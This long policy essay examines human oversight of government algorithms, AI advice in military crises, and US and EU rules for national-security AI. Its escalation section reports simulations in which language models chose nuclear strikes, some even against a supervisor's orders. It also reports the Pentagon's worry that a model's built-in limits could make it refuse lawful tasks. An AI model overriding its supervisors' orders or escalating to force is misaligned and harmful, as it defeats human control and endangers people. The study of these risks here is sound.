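In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

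Green argues that none of these approaches reliably prevents harm. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every result. Discretion helps only if people can recognise bad advice, which they often can't. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants, which increased the number in jail.

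Policies that ask for meaningful review usually expect the reviewer to understand the software and weigh its advice against other factors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to trust wrong recommendations. Other studies found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

He then argues that the requirement can do harm. Officials may adopt a flawed system because they assume that reviewers will catch its mistakes, and then blame the reviewers for the ones they miss. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the city's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and his commander.

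Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works, and then to get public approval before using the system. A security agency could test its reviewers as he proposes, but would find it harder to publish the results without revealing how to avoid detection.

The main reply is that review sometimes works and better design could make it work more often. Green himself cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The EU requires staff to review passenger matches individually, and they rejected more than 80% of them. Green accepts that better design could help but doubts it could fully solve the problem, because reviewers would still have to check software that an agency adopted for being better than they are.

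One of Green's recommendations does not suit the search for rare threats. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. But when threats are rare, most alerts are false, so frequent overrides are normal. A system that is wrong 96% of the time can still provide useful leads if police check each match against other evidence before arresting anyone. In Detroit, according to Green, police arrested a man solely because of a match.

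Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to name a person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting. This could encourage careful review if that person can delay a strike or demand more staff. Without that power, naming someone would only settle in advance who gets blamed. Senior officials who set the alert threshold and the number of analysts should also be accountable for how much time each reviewer gets.

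### Ways to improve review

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's recommendation is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. Green cites two studies in which a similar step improved decisions made with an algorithm. Reading the file without help takes more time, so the office in the example could not do this properly for all 10,000 alerts, but it could for the 500 that analysts want to act on. The second reviewer would receive each of those files without the score or the first reviewer's verdict.

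Showing uncertainty might also help if it tells reviewers how likely someone with a given score is to be a real threat. A score of 87 out of 100 looks like an 87% chance of guilt. "Two of the last 200 people with this score were real threats" would be much harder to misread, but the agency can only say this if it has investigated all 200. People differ in how they respond to such information. In the West Point experiment, cadets paid attention to how well the adviser was said to have been tested, while comparable members of the public largely ignored it.

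An agency can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding cases to their queue whose right answers it already knows. In the example, each analyst reads 500 alerts a day but sees a real threat only about once every two days, too seldom to learn much from experience. Adding 100 planted cases a day across the whole team would take about 1% of the analysts' time. Hawley quotes a similar recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

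An agency can also use planted cases to measure automation bias directly. It could give the same harmless file to two groups of analysts, with a high score for one and a low score for the other. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second want to act on the file, the higher score has raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. With 100 readings in each group, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the agency would need several hundred readings for a precise estimate. It would also have to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them.

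Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval to override the software. Green says researchers still need to evaluate these measures. The records could reveal where the software fails, but the extra work may discourage people from disagreeing with it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form, an analyst with 58 seconds per alert will be tempted to accept. The agency could instead require the form for the harsher decision, regardless of what the software recommends. It should also check a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. If managers investigate only missed threats, analysts will learn that accepting a false alert is safer for their careers.

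Software could also decline to give a score when a record is old or an important detail is missing. The Patriot display could have warned the crew that the missing reply was less suspicious because their battery lacked some identification codes. But at Minab, officers reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. A warning would be more effective if it blocked any harsher step until someone supplied the missing information. The software can't do this too often, or analysts will again face thousands of unsorted cases.

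### Measures that expire

Even a good review will miss some errors. In the example, two independent reviewers would still approve about 25 false alerts a day. An expiry date limits the damage by ending a measure automatically unless an official renews it. Without one, the affected person has to discover the mistake, find the right office and persuade it to act.

Suppose an agency freezes 100 accounts, 99 of them by mistake, and innocent customers take an average of 60 days to get a freeze lifted. Together, they lose 5,940 days of access. Now suppose each freeze expires after three days unless officials renew it, and they wrongly renew ten of the 99. Those ten customers lose about 600 days in total and the other 89 lose 267, which is 85% less than before. Spending 30 minutes on each renewal decision would take 50 hours of staff time. The risk is that officials fail to renew the one justified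 freeze and the money disappears.

Letting a measure expire unless an official renews it works only if the official reconsiders the case. An official who rereads the same file will probably reach the same conclusion, so the agency should require information that was not available the first time, and preferably a different official. The measure also has to expire before it causes lasting harm, such as a missed rent payment.

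Agencies can also begin with a milder measure. A bank might hold one suspicious payment while it checks the customer's identity, and freeze the whole account only if the check supports the suspicion. During the check, the customer can still buy food and the bank can still stop the payment. Holding one payment may not be enough, though, if the money could leave through many small ones.

An expiry date doesn't help with an act that nobody can undo, such as an air strike. The safeguard has to come before the act, for example as a second approval from someone with different information. In the Patriot case, that person could have been an officer at headquarters with a wider view of the airspace. But the crew had only a minute, and waiting for an answer during a real missile attack could have been fatal. Exempting shots at ballistic missiles from the second approval would not have fully solved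 this, because the software had mistaken the F/A-18 for one.

Some checks can be set up before an emergency. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes reserved for friendly aircraft returning to base. If the Tornado had been in a corridor that the Patriot crew knew about, the crew would have had a reason to doubt the alert without calling anyone.

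## How automated advice and automatic rules can escalate a crisis

Unlike a bank customer whose account is wrongly frozen, a government that feels wronged can retaliate, and the other side may then retaliate in turn. Interstate escalation is a rise in the severity of the measures states take against each other, from export bans to nuclear strikes.

Automated systems could contribute to the escalation of a crisis in three ways. Software may advise leaders to use more force than they otherwise would, faster operations may leave them less time to check a warning, and automatic measures on each side may trigger each other. No public record shows that a language model's advice has escalated a real crisis, so the evidence about advice biased toward force comes from simulations.

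Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). But a model that drafts a leader's options can still influence the decision.

### Advice that favours force

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of five language models in simulations of eight countries, with the same model playing every country in a given simulation. Each simulation started with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated early on and in no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions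 were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the models may have learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which they think covers how states escalate more than how they step back.

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have behaved similarly. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

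*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. In each turn of the 21 games, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing.

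All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained.

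The game also rewarded force, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A model that plays to win under such rules will tend to escalate, even if it might advise a real president differently.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests models on single decisions instead. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, built it with the company Scale AI. It has 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9%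 of its answers, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random.

This figure is much lower than Payne's 95% partly because the two count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, almost half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.98³² = 48%). The rules of the game and the way each side reacted to the other probably explain the rest of the gap.

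The advice also varies with the country that receives it. The team's earlier paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 66,473 questions based on 400 scenarios. When given only two options, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. No model advised China, Russia or India to use force that often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were significantly less escalatory than those three models. The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3 to the more escalatory group.

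Neither benchmark has correct answers, so a high score for force does not prove that the advice was bad. States have different militaries and doctrines, so a good adviser might treat them differently. But the results show that a ministry's choice of supplier could affect how forceful its advice is, and an official who consults only one model would have no way to notice.

### How much depends on the question

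A user may be able to make a model more cautious fairly easily. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. A higher score in the table means more escalation.

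| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

When instructed to de-escalate, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

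Ten runs per setting with a single model are limited evidence for that conclusion. The study also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so its results don't distinguish prudent restraint from giving in. A low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is cautious. In the 2025 benchmark, the open models ran at a temperature of zero and still differed widely. An official who wants forceful options can also ask for them in 50 words.

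Changes not intended as safeguards, such as switching the language of a prompt, can affect a model's advice as much as safeguards do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models launched strikes in at least two-thirds of runs in every language and scenario.

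Touchent designed the test so that launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. The prompt presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. In a real crisis, refusing might be a model's safest response, and this test made refusal less likely.

A model can give different advice even when a question is worded identically. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a random order. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, a variation that an official who asks once would not see.

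### Would people be more careful?

The simulations measure tendencies in the advice, not how often a government would follow it. A simulated leader does not have to persuade a cabinet and puts no real people at risk. In a real government, many people can object before a recommendation becomes an order.

These studies also become outdated quickly. Developers have already released successors to all three models in Payne's study. Several generations of models have shown escalation, so it is unlikely to be specific to one release, but the tests differ too much to show whether newer models are better or worse.

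People escalate too. Payne's games had no human players, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%. Under rules that reward force, people might also have used nuclear weapons in most games. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models were, but they rely on other studies for this.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses of models and national-security experts to a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne summarises the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive", which is stronger than the wording Touchent quotes from it. The comparison gives some reason to worry about models' advice in a conventional crisis, but it included no nuclear options, so it does not show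 whether experts would use nuclear weapons less often than models.

### Less time to check a warning

AI could also speed up a crisis without giving any advice on force. Garcia argues in *AI in military decision-making* that the speed of these systems could push leaders of nuclear-armed states to authorise a response before they fully understand the situation. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that decision times of several hours helped stop Cold War proxy conflicts from turning into wars between the great powers, and they expect AI to shorten those times. Both arguments concern possible rather than recorded harm.

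Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to interpret the warning, leaving 18 to decide. If software cuts the analysis to two minutes, leaders have 28. But if the armed forces then plan to respond within 15 minutes of the warning, because they expect the opponent to move faster too, leaders have only 13. Whether leaders gain time depends on whether commanders use the minutes saved to check the warning or to act sooner.

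An older false alarm, from a system without modern AI, shows why those minutes matter. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.

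Petrov's point about the number of missiles can be expressed in probabilities. Suppose that 1% of real attacks would begin with only five missiles, and that the new system falsely reported five missiles on 1% of quiet nights. The alarm would then be equally likely with or without an attack, so it should not change an officer's estimate of the danger.

Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so we can't be sure that he alone prevented a war. But he had a reason for doubt that the computer's assessment did not include, and there was enough time for radar to support it. If a rule had automatically treated five detected launches as an attack, there would have been no chance to consider his doubt or wait for the radar.

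### When each side's rule triggers the other's

A mistake is harder to stop once the other side has responded to it. In Payne's simulation, only the side that escalated by accident knew it was an accident. The opponent saw a hostile act and had to decide how to respond.

Automatic rules can turn such a mistake into a cycle of retaliation. Suppose two states, A and B, each automatically respond to the other's latest trade restrictions by restricting one and a half times as many companies. Because of a faulty ownership record, A restricts 16 of B's companies by mistake and discovers the error two days later. The table compares immediate responses with responses that officials first review for three days.

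| Day | Automatic response | Response after a three-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A restricts 16 companies by mistake | A restricts 16 companies by mistake |
| 1 | B restricts 24 | B reviews A's step |
| 2 | A restricts 36 | A finds the error and lifts the restrictions |
| 3 | B restricts 54 | B has nothing left to respond to |
| 4 | A restricts 81 | No further steps |
| Total | 211 companies | 16 companies, for two days |

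With automatic responses, A also finds its error on day 2, but by then B has restricted 24 companies, which triggers A's rule. Lifting the first 16 restrictions does not stop the loop, because each rule reacts only to the other side's last step.

The delay works here because it is longer than the time A needs to find the mistake. If officials took one extra day and then approved every response, the same 211 restrictions would still follow, only more slowly. Officials have to use the time to find out whether the other side acted intentionally.

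Restraint by one side can also be enough to stop escalation. Suppose A answers each of B's steps with one a times as large, and B answers each of A's with one b times as large. Each full round then multiplies the size of the measures by a × b. If a and b are both 1.5, the measures grow by a factor of 2.25 per round. If A instead responds with half as many restrictions as B last imposed, while B keeps its rule, the factor is 0.75 and the dispute shrinks. Real governments rarely follow such exact formulas, and one that always responds weakly may invite further pressure.

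### The trade dispute of autumn 2025

An automatic rule can affect parties its drafters gave little thought to, even when officials choose each step themselves. This happened in a 2025 dispute between the United States, China and the Netherlands. There is no sign that AI played a part.

The US affiliates rule covered companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. It applied to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the list since December 2024.

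| Date in 2025 | Step | Was it a response? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | The US affiliates rule takes effect | Its stated aim was to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia's decisions | Disputed; it cited failings in the company's management |
| 4 October | China bans exports of some products from Nexperia's Chinese operation | Yes, to the Dutch action |
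| 9 October | China announces much wider controls on rare earths | Partly, it seems, to the affiliates rule |
| 10 October | President Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff from 1 November | Yes, to the rare-earth controls |
| 30 October | Trump and President Xi Jinping agree a truce | It covers both the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls |
| 10 November | The US suspends the affiliates rule | Yes, under the truce |
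| 19 November | The Dutch government suspends its order | It followed talks with China |

The link between the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls is the hardest to judge. China's commerce ministry complained on 12 October that the US rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, and its own new controls included a similar 50 percent ownership test. But governments seldom draft such detailed regulations in ten days, so the US rule may have influenced the timing of China's controls more than their content. China had other grievances too, including new US port fees on Chinese ships.

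The threat of US restrictions was part of the background to the Dutch order, even if management failings were the main reason for it. Records published by an Amsterdam court show that US officials had warned the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave before the company could get an exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of about 170 extra licence applications a year could not account for other governments' reactions. By the end of October, carmakers were warning of chip shortages and Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The direct cause was China's export ban, two steps away from the American rule. Secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with a country such as Iran, can similarly draw in third countries.

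Delays built into the measures helped to contain the dispute. The tariff was due to start on 1 November and much of the Chinese package in December, so negotiators could reach a truce before these took effect. The ban on Nexperia's exports had no such delay, and it stopped a car factory. It also took longer to undo. In late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory, and the two halves of the company were still in conflict after both governments had eased their measures.

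### How AI could help in a crisis

Better software might have caught some of these problems early. Before the United States issued the affiliates rule, a program that traces ownership could have shown officials that the rule would cover a major supplier to the car industry. In 1983, software that compared the satellite's alarm with radar data and the angle of the sun might have identified the fault sooner than a person could. Kempkey and colleagues mostly expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate, but they accept that crisis-management tools could limit this effect.

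War games are another possible use. Elbaum and Panter point out that planners can run many more simulations with language models than with people. A staff could use these simulations to look for ways an opponent might misread a planned move. Payne sees similar promise, provided that researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they do not. No published trial has yet compared how well crisis teams perform with and without such tools, so the benefits are as uncertain as the risks.

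Staff who use a model for advice can at least show how inconsistent it is. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the countries involved. If the advice is to make a threat in three of five runs and not to escalate in the other two, a minister should see that split and not just one confidently worded answer.

A government cannot learn what another intended by testing the models. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the two leaders met in May 2026, Jensen and Atalan also called for a permanent channel through which the United States and China could ask each other whether an apparent signal was official policy, a machine error or someone else's manipulation. The United States announced an AI-incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'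 dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the example of the two trade rules, A could use such a channel on day 2 to tell B that the 16 restrictions were a mistake, but this would help only if B's officials could still stop their own response.

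## Who oversees these systems

An agency that runs a faulty system may miss the fault or have reasons not to look for it. Outsiders can help if they have the power to see the system, demand tests, stop its use and publish what they find. Few overseers have all four powers. Inspectors general and congressional committees can see a great deal but can't stop an agency from using a system. The officials who can stop it usually work for the agency that runs it.

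### The 2024 rules and what replaced them

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set detailed rules for AI in national-security systems, which are government computer systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons.

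The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without warning the reader. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also had to keep a human involved in the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

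Other uses counted as high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist to inform a decision about their liberty, job or visa. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and test it in realistic conditions. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate it where practicable. The agency also had to look for large differences in accuracy or precision between demographic groups and guard against automation bias.

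These requirements resemble what the National Research Council asked for in 2008, but the government itself was responsible for enforcing the framework, and nobody could sue to enforce it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations. The framework promised the public a yearly count of waivers, but the count would not show what had been waived.

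Agencies had until 22 April 2025 to start the assessments, so the requirement applied for less than 14 months. The school strike in Minab happened during that time. No public assessment of Maven is known, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon did an assessment and missed the danger, or never did one.

President Trump withdrew the rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, since NSM-25 had ordered it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened agencies with ideological mandates and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors.

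| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum and framework | No longer in force |
| NSPM-11 | In force |
| New policy for AI in national-security systems | Due by 3 September, no public version known |
| Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Due by 3 September, contents secret |
| Revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Due by 3 September, no public confirmation of a new version |
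| Standard testing methods | Due by 3 October for internal review |
| M-25-21, the civilian rules | In force, but not for national-security systems |

Some agencies' own rules from the Biden period may also survive, because NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise their policies after the new guidance appears.

Observers disagree about how much has changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), read it and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious turn. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael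 Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the automation-bias experiments, saw more continuity than change.

Both presidents hold commanders responsible for how they use AI, as Horowitz says, but agencies no longer have a public list of forbidden uses or a known duty to assess a threat score before using it. NSPM-11 does forbid agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. Unlawful surveillance was already illegal, so what matters in practice is who decides what is lawful, and Nguyen notes that the memorandum leaves this open.

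The new policy could restore some of the lost duties. NSPM-11 asks the drafters, the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, to stay close to the civilian rules where appropriate. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the committee's members include the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the office of the director of national intelligence. The agencies that use these systems will therefore help write the rules for them.

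### What the civilian rules cover

The budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless they grant a waiver.

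M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national-security system. This exclusion depends on the computer system, so two tools used for the same purpose can fall under different rules. The memorandum would normally apply if the Treasury used AI to research sanctions targets in an unclassified case system, but not if an analyst did the same research on a classified network. Software that rates travellers or visa holders can be covered or excluded, depending on the system it is part of.

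The words "principal basis" leave another gap. Suppose border software flags a traveller, and an officer questions her and refuses entry. The agency could argue that the decision rested on the interview, even though the officer questioned her only because of the flag. Extending the rule to any score that triggers a harsher step would close this gap, but it would also cover far more systems.

Under the Treasury's compliance plan for M-25-21, bureaus assess their own AI uses, and a board of senior Treasury officials reviews the results and can reclassify a use as high-impact. Malik, the department's chief AI officer, writes that the Treasury will suspend access to a non-compliant system, halt its operation and secure its data. He does not expect to need any waivers. The board can review only the uses that bureaus report, and the plan gives no outside body the power to order a test.

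### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside departments who have broad legal access to records and publish many of their findings. Much of what is known about American threat scoring comes from them, including that the terrorist watchlist contained errors and that the Pentagon was short of staff to vet research awards. They can recommend changes but can't impose them. Quiet Skies, for example, ran for another five years after Homeland Security's inspector general criticised it.

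The independence of inspectors general also has limits. The secretaries of defense, homeland security and the Treasury may halt an inspector general's inquiry on certain national-security grounds, but Congress must receive notice. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

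Congress has the strongest formal powers. Its committees can question officials under oath and see classified programmes, and Congress as a whole can ban a system or refuse to pay for it. It has more trouble getting facts in time, as the unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike shows. Senator Warren demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, would require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any waiver from the autonomous-weapons directive within 30 days of issuing it and explain its reasons. The requirement would not cover software like Maven that only recommends targets.

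The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was created to examine counterterrorism programmes. It can see classified material and publish reports, but it can't stop a programme. Its remit doesn't cover sanctions or export controls unrelated to terrorism. Its 2023 report gave the public an unusually detailed account of Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

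In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Two of them sued. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) described the board as "in limbo" in June. On 17 November the two members' lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The board has not been publicly confirmed to have regained a quorum, so it probably can't issue new official reports.

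The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, can stop some collection before it starts. Under Section 702, it approves, for up to a year at a time, the categories of information and the procedures for choosing targets, but the agencies choose the individual targets. A judge can therefore rule on the procedures without seeing how software ranked a particular person.

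Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but the collection did not stop. Legal experts believe the court's last approval keeps it going until March 2027, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*. That approval is secret, and EPIC has sued for the opinion, which the group says describes "major compliance problems". *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late November that the deadline for publishing the opinion had passed ten weeks earlier. Nothing shows that AI caused those problems, but there is no public account of them as members of Congress consider whether to renew the programme.

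### The Pentagon's strategy and its suppliers

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and set up a board with the power to waive internal requirements that slowed this down. An independent tester would have about 20 working days to examine a new model, or less if the supplier had to fix anything. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts.

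Suppliers can also control how these systems are used through contracts. They can refuse to sell, or sell on condition that the buyer does not use the product for certain purposes. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses".

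Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon rejected both. In March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

The Pentagon argued that Claude's built-in limits could make it refuse a lawful task during a military operation. This concern has a serious democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly and would not sabotage its own model, and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

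The courts have split, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because the law behind it requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and enforcing a contract in good faith does not qualify. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

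On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers any person who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story, reports that the dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions.

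On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority's reading could make almost any government contractor a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, but the ruling does not ban Claude across the government.

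The Pentagon has less reason to fear a limit that a supplier states before the contract is signed, because commanders can plan around it or buy another product. A limit that arrives in an update halfway through an operation is more dangerous because it could get people killed, whatever the supplier's motive. The Pentagon could have dealt with that danger by requiring its approval for every update. Hegseth found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but three months later NSPM-11 ordered agencies to use contract clauses or other means for much the same purpose.

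NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Because a supplier that insists on such limits now risks losing its government business, suppliers' limits are a weak substitute for law. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits instead.

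Contracts can also improve oversight when the buyer wants it. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September require suppliers of AI coding tools to let designated officials audit and monitor how the tools are used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must record which models and versions they used. Similar terms for targeting or threat-scoring software would help investigators trace how a mistake happened.

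Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it concerns the companies' own controls, including an external auditor. None of its reported terms limits how an agency uses a model, so it does not fill the gap in oversight. An auditor might find a fault in a model that the Pentagon also uses, but would have no right under the accord to inspect the Pentagon's version or its results.

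### What European law leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates it. But if an intelligence agency and a police force use the same software, the Act can cover the police force's use. Even then the public may learn little, because police and border authorities will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that is closed to the public.

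The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has a similar gap. Countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, though these activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all.

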